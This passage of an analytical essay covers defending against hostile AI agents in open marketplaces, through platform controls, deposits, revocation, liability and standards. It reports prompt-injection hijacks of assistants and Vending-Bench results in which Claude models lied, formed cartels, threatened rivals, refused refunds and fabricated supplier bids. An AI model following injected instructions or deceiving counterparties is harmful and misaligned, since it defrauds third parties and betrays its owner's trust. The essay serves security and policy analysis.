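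Sonnet 5 was among the most resistant models in Anthropic's tests, and Claude Code was running in its auto mode. The zeros in the table come from browser tasks, so the Friendly Fire result doesn't contradict them, but it does show that they are weak evidence about other tasks. Friendly Fire is a proof of concept and doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. It also didn't test Opus 5, which came out two weeks later.

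The AI Now Institute argues that developers can't fix the weakness in the model itself, because models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It also rejects human approval as a solution, because people under time pressure tend to trust the machine and suffer from "prompt fatigue". This advice is sensible for a power station, but for ordinary owners it would rule out most useful agents, probably including one that has access to a bank account and books a boiler service.

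The argument is strongest against defences that depend on a model's judgement. It is weaker against CaMeL or a spending limit, which are designed on the assumption that the model may be fooled. The same reasoning suggests that a guard agent inspecting the boiler company's messages shouldn't have access to the calendar or the card, and should be able to return only a verdict such as "pass" or "hold". Then, if the company fools the guard, the owner loses only a warning.

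### What distrust costs

Defences can also make an agent worse at cooperating. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné et al., 2025) simulated teams of agents in which an attacker controlled one member and used it to corrupt the others. It tested general safety instructions and "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. Both defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents worse at working together.

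Training an agent to resist adversarial agents may also contribute to misconduct by the agent itself. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machine businesses. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business skills and training in resisting adversarial agents, and left both out when it trained Opus 4.8.

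Anderson's claim that the behaviour then disappeared is slightly too strong. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model no longer showed the earlier kind of deception or power-seeking, but it still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors. It also did much worse at running the business than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the model as somewhat less robust against prompt injection than Opus 4.7, though Anthropic says its other safeguards close this gap in practice.

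This looks like a trade-off between resisting manipulation and treating others honestly, but the evidence doesn't isolate it. Anthropic removed the training in making money and the training in resisting liars at the same time, and the training in making money seems at least as likely to have caused the lying. Other things will also have changed between the two models.

Opus 5 adds to the suspicion but does not confirm it. It resists injections far better than Opus 4.8, and it made a record average of $11,182 in a simulated year of competitive vending while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It is unknown whether Opus 5 received some form of the discarded training. Anthropic rated it the company's most aligned model so far in a general behavioural audit, so such audits may miss how an agent acts when it has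 rivals to beat.

An assistant with similar habits might invent a cheaper quote to push the boiler company's price down, or refuse to pay for a part that the boiler needs. Some owners wouldn't mind the invented quote, but the company would, and its agent might learn to distrust assistants. Spending limits and restricted data don't carry this risk, because they don't change the model's attitude to strangers. That is a good reason to rely on them as far as the task allows, and to rely less on the model's own suspicion.

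## What platforms, standards and law can do

A spending limit protects one owner from the boiler company's agent, but that agent can try the same trick on the next customer. No customer can expel it from the marketplace, find out whom else it has approached or make its owner pay for the damage. Those steps require someone with wider powers, such as the platform, the companies that issue accounts and process payments, or a government.

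### Seven shared defences

| Defence | Who must act | What they need to know | How a hostile agent might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rules | The platform | Who is behind a new account, or what they stand to lose | Take over an account that the platform has already admitted |
| Rate limits | The platform | How much each party sends, across all its accounts | Spread the traffic over more accounts |
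| Removal of hostile content | The platform and any site with a copy | What the text does to agents that read it | Reword it, or link to a page outside the platform |
| Detection of patterns across accounts | The platform, sometimes with others | Timing, wording and payments for many accounts | Vary its behaviour, or wait |
| Shared warnings | Victims, platforms and someone to check reports | Evidence that others can use | File false reports |
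| Revocation | Whoever issued the access, and every service that accepts it | Which agents are compromised | Do its damage before the news arrives |
| Repair | Platforms, payment companies and owners | What the agent changed, and whom it reached | Move the money, or leave copies behind |

Rate limits depend on knowing which accounts belong together. If a site allows each account 100 messages a day, someone with 88 accounts, the average on Moltbook, can send 8,800. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fraud of this kind in which one person generated music by computer and set up fake accounts to stream it, costing Spotify millions of dollars.

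Some attack patterns become visible only when someone compares many accounts. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that researchers traced most of the prompt injections they observed on the site to one malicious actor. Expelling that actor would have helped every reader, but an owner whose agent saw only one of the posts could not have known that the others came from the same source.

Platforms can also actively look for hostile agents. Nichols and colleagues suggest decoys, such as a fake database that attracts agents looking for something to steal. They expect collusion to be harder to detect, because specialised agents also coordinate for legitimate reasons. The Gradient Institute proposes that organisations in a shared market pool their monitoring data and use a "circuit breaker" when prices move together suspiciously. But honest sellers also raise prices together when wholesale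 costs go up, and a hostile agent could imitate collusion to get a market closed.

Chan and colleagues propose a separate entrance for agents, called an agent channel. If a worm spreads, the platform can close the channel while people continue to use the site. A hostile agent would probably pose as a person to avoid the channel. The platform can discourage this by making the channel faster and putting stricter limits on the entrance for people, but some agents will still get through.

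These measures require the platform to collect information, which then needs protection. Tran reports that Moltbook's open database exposed access tokens, private messages and almost 35,000 owners' email addresses. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to monitor agents without compromising their users' privacy as an unsolved problem.

### Warnings, revocation and repair

The company that runs a hijacked agent may not see the harm the agent does to those who receive its messages. Chan and colleagues therefore want recipients, both people and agents, to be able to report incidents. Companies may hesitate to admit their own failures, so the researchers point to aviation, where confidential reporting makes such admissions easier. Attackers could flood the system with convincing false reports, but requiring a verified identity from everyone who files a report would make this harder.

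In 2025, Nichols and colleagues found that companies had no obligation and little incentive to report weaknesses in AI systems. They propose an independent international consortium that would assign standard identifiers to newly discovered agents and classify malicious behaviour. A description of an agent's methods would probably stay useful longer than its identifier, because an attacker can easily rename the agent.

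Revocation has to be fast. If services check a list of compromised agents once an hour, an agent that sends one message per second can reach 3,600 recipients between checks. It may also have created other agents to do part of the work. In Chan and colleagues' design, each agent's ID links it to the agent that created it, so a service can block the whole group.

Blocking an agent doesn't undo what it has done. In October 2026, three US agencies, including NIST, published practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their limits during training or testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend revoking any credentials the agent obtained, rebuilding affected systems from versions known to be clean, and notifying the owners of every system it exploited, including those that were not its final target.

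Chan and colleagues call the reversal of an agent's actions a "rollback". Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and a messaging service could withdraw a worm's messages. Two owners could also agree that a sale becomes void if an independent party finds that one agent manipulated the other. Merchants may resist, because they can't plan stock around sales that might be reversed. Some harm is also irreversible, because even if a bank returns $60, the boiler company still knows when the house is empty.

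False beliefs are difficult to correct even when one owner controls all the agents. The Gradient Institute describes an experiment in which an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file named as if it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the file had been corrupted and tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. An owner with saved checkpoints can return the whole group to an earlier state, but loses any good work done since then. In an open ecosystem, nobody can reset every agent that believed a lie.

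### Who pays for an insecure agent

Suppose keeping an assistant secure costs its owner $50 a year in money and inconvenience. This prevents an average of $30 a year in losses to the owner and $100 in losses to others, such as customers who would have received fraudulent invoices. The precaution is worth $130 a year in total, but an owner who considers only their own losses won't take it.

Liability can correct this if victims can use it. If victims always recovered their losses from the owner, the owner would save the full $130 by being careful. If they can trace the agent and win their case only one time in four, the owner saves $30 + $25 = $55, which is barely enough to make being careful worthwhile. At one time in ten, the owner would save only $40 by being careful and is better off being careless.

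A deposit does not require anyone to sue. Suppose a marketplace holds a $200 deposit from each seller, and a hostile seller's agent takes $80 for a boiler part that it never sends. If the marketplace detects the fraud, it returns the $80 to the buyer and keeps the deposit. Otherwise, the seller keeps the $80 and eventually gets the deposit back. If *p* is the probability of detection, the average profit is:

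80(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 80 − 280*p*

The fraud breaks even on average when the detection rate *p* is about 29%. At 20%, it earns $24 on average, and at 40% it loses $32. Without the deposit, it would be profitable at any detection rate below 100%.

A larger deposit can make up for poor detection, but honest sellers lose more when they are wrongly penalised. At a detection rate of 5%, the marketplace would need a deposit of more than $1,520 to deter an $80 fraud. If it also wrongly penalised 1% of honest sales, a deposit of that size would cost honest sellers an average of $15.20 per sale.

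The calculation also assumes one fraud per deposit. A seller that cheats ten buyers before anyone notices can gain $800, so the detection rate would have to exceed 80%. The marketplace could instead hold each payment until the buyer confirms delivery, although a dishonest buyer could then deny receiving the part. A deposit doesn't deter a hijacker, who risks someone else's money, but it gives the agent's owner a reason to keep the agent secure.

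A fee costs honest and hostile agents the same, so it works best against attacks that need many accounts and earn little from each. An excluded attacker can return for the price of a new account. Insurance can compensate victims whom an agent's owner couldn't afford to pay, and insurers can charge careful owners less. But an insured owner has less reason to be careful (moral hazard). Chan and colleagues expect the same problem with rollbacks, and suggest offering them only to users who pay a premium or part of each loss. Insurers also need to know how often agents go wrong. Records of the actions that human overseers reject might help them estimate this.

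Platforms also have an incentive to keep fake accounts, which make them look busier and cost money to remove. Chan and colleagues give a parallel from social media, where sensational content can increase advertising revenue and large companies have not offered users finer control over it.

### Certificates and binding promises

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for shared systems outside agents that influence how agents interact. They compare training an agent to driving lessons, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. Besides IDs, channels, incident reports and rollbacks, they propose certificates and ways for agents to make binding promises.

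A certificate might state which tools an agent can use or how often a person reviews its actions. Other agents could then refuse to deal with agents that lack one, much as browsers warn about insecure websites. But similar seals for websites have a poor record. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without any checks. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that websites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without, perhaps because dishonest sites had more to gain from having one.

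Even an accurate certificate for a single agent doesn't show how that agent will behave with others. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin and colleagues point out that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test their agents together. They propose neutral test environments for agents from different companies.

Binding promises could help with problems like the flooded job queue. Each agent could promise to limit its requests if the others do the same, with an automatic penalty for breaking the promise. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement, can enforce this when the blockchain has the necessary data, but they can't detect whether a boiler works. Enforceable promises would also help sellers fix prices, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better cooperation between agents can harm outsiders.

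These are mostly research proposals that nobody has tested on a large scale. Some could help early adopters immediately. For example, a company that can reverse its agent's mistakes benefits even if no other company can, whereas an agent ID is useful only if other services recognise it.

### Binding, voluntary and proposed rules

As of December 2026, the binding rules that apply to hostile agents are mostly general laws, such as fraud, negligence and contract law. US consumers can dispute fraudulent credit card charges. The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not oblige an agent to identify itself to another agent.

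The main US programme is voluntary. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* claims that the launch makes agent risk a "regulatory compliance obligation", but also predicts that the resulting guidance will be voluntary. The guidance could still become a standard in practice if customers and courts start to rely on it.

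NIST's work on identity began with agents inside companies. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues explicitly excludes external agents from untrusted sources in the initial project. The ten principles that followed in October also cover consumers, and NIST plans demonstrations in both company and consumer settings, according to Biometric Update. This wider scope still doesn't amount to a plan for dealing with a hostile stranger's agent.

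The October incident practices are voluntary too, and they have a similar gap. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. According to National Law Review, if an agent follows a prompt injection, the attacker counts as having instructed it, so a hijack is not in itself a control incident. It may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident under existing rules.

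MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunctions. Participants in the workshop behind these plans warned that attacks and failures may unfold faster than people can react.

The Frontier Model Forum brief of June 2026 is also voluntary. It mainly covers protections for individual agents and leaves open how websites and agents should signal that they are trustworthy. The Gradient Institute study, which the Australian government published in August, covers open ecosystems in the most detail, but it is an analysis and sets no rules. It describes two options for organisations when no authority governs all the agents. They can restrict their own agents tightly, or have them deal only with agents that follow the same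 voluntary standards. The registers and reputation systems needed for the second option are not yet widely available.

### Who answers for the harm

Suppose an attacker uses a marketplace to send a small firm's assistant a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and emails a customer an invoice with false bank details, and the customer pays the attacker $2,000. The firm had let the assistant send invoices without review. The model's provider knew that such attacks sometimes work, and the marketplace had ignored two complaints about the attacker's account.

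The attacker has the weakest legal defence but is the hardest to find. The customer can't sue the assistant, because AI agents are not legal entities, so the firm is the obvious defendant. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether the firm took reasonable care, and there is little established practice to compare its conduct with. National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care. But they mainly address organisations that train or test agents, so it would be hard to justify applying them to a small firm whose assistant was hijacked.

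The provider may have warned its users and limited its liability in its terms of service, but the customer never agreed to those terms. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products covers software. However, it compensates individuals for harm such as injury, property damage or the loss of private data, so it would probably not cover a misdirected payment. US law has long protected platforms from most claims over what their users post, but it is less clear how this protection applies if a platform's own agent summarises a malicious post and passes it on.

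Payment rules are uncertain for similar reasons. A charge made with a stolen card number is plainly fraudulent, but if a hijacked assistant makes a payment using access the cardholder gave it, the bank may argue that the cardholder authorised the payment.

The Frontier Model Forum divides practical responsibility among those involved. Developers should make models harder to fool, and companies that offer agents should restrict their access and keep logs where appropriate. Merchants and websites may be able to check what an agent is authorised to do. Users decide how much access to grant, which determines how much damage a failure can do. The division is sensible, but it doesn't settle who pays when several parties fail at once, and the Forum is an industry body with an interest in that question.

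A common principle in the economics of law is to place liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Here, that might be the marketplace, which only had to act on a complaint, or the firm, which could have required approval for new bank details. It would rarely be a home user who accepted a product's default settings. Making users responsible for everything their agents do is a simple rule, but it gives providers less reason to choose safe defaults.

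Dividing the loss also requires evidence, which may be scattered across several companies. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop stressed that responders need access to this evidence and clear responsibilities across vendors. Tools that link an agent to its owner would help establish who was involved, but Chan and colleagues note that these tools don't settle how to divide the liability.

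### Central gatekeepers or open arrangements

A central gatekeeper, such as the operator of a large platform or of a single register of approved agents, can act quickly. It can see all the accounts, expel an attacker everywhere at once, and give victims one place to complain. It can also require security measures that owners would otherwise skip.

The main danger of a gatekeeper is that everyone depends on its competence and honesty. Moltbook was the gatekeeper for its agents, and its misconfigured database put their accounts at risk. A gatekeeper can also use security as an excuse to shut out competitors. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could prevent agents from taking their reputations elsewhere, just as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google.

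Under an open arrangement, many registers and platforms follow common standards, and owners choose which to trust. A failure at one need not compromise the rest, and an agent that one platform excludes unfairly can use another. But an expelled attacker can also move to another platform, and nobody has the authority to make everyone fix a shared weakness.

Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other where to send traffic. Any provider can claim to have a route to any destination, and the protocol does not verify the claim. In 2008, a Pakistani provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it offline worldwide. A version that can verify such claims exists, but Chan and colleagues report that adoption has been slow, partly because the benefits depend on enough other providers switching too.

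Services can share some defences and run others separately. A shared list of compromised agents is most useful if every service checks it, while a discussion site can set its own admission rules without much risk to others. Several organisations could maintain the list together, so that no single company decides which agents are on it. A wrongly listed agent would still be cut off everywhere, so its owner would need a quick way to appeal.
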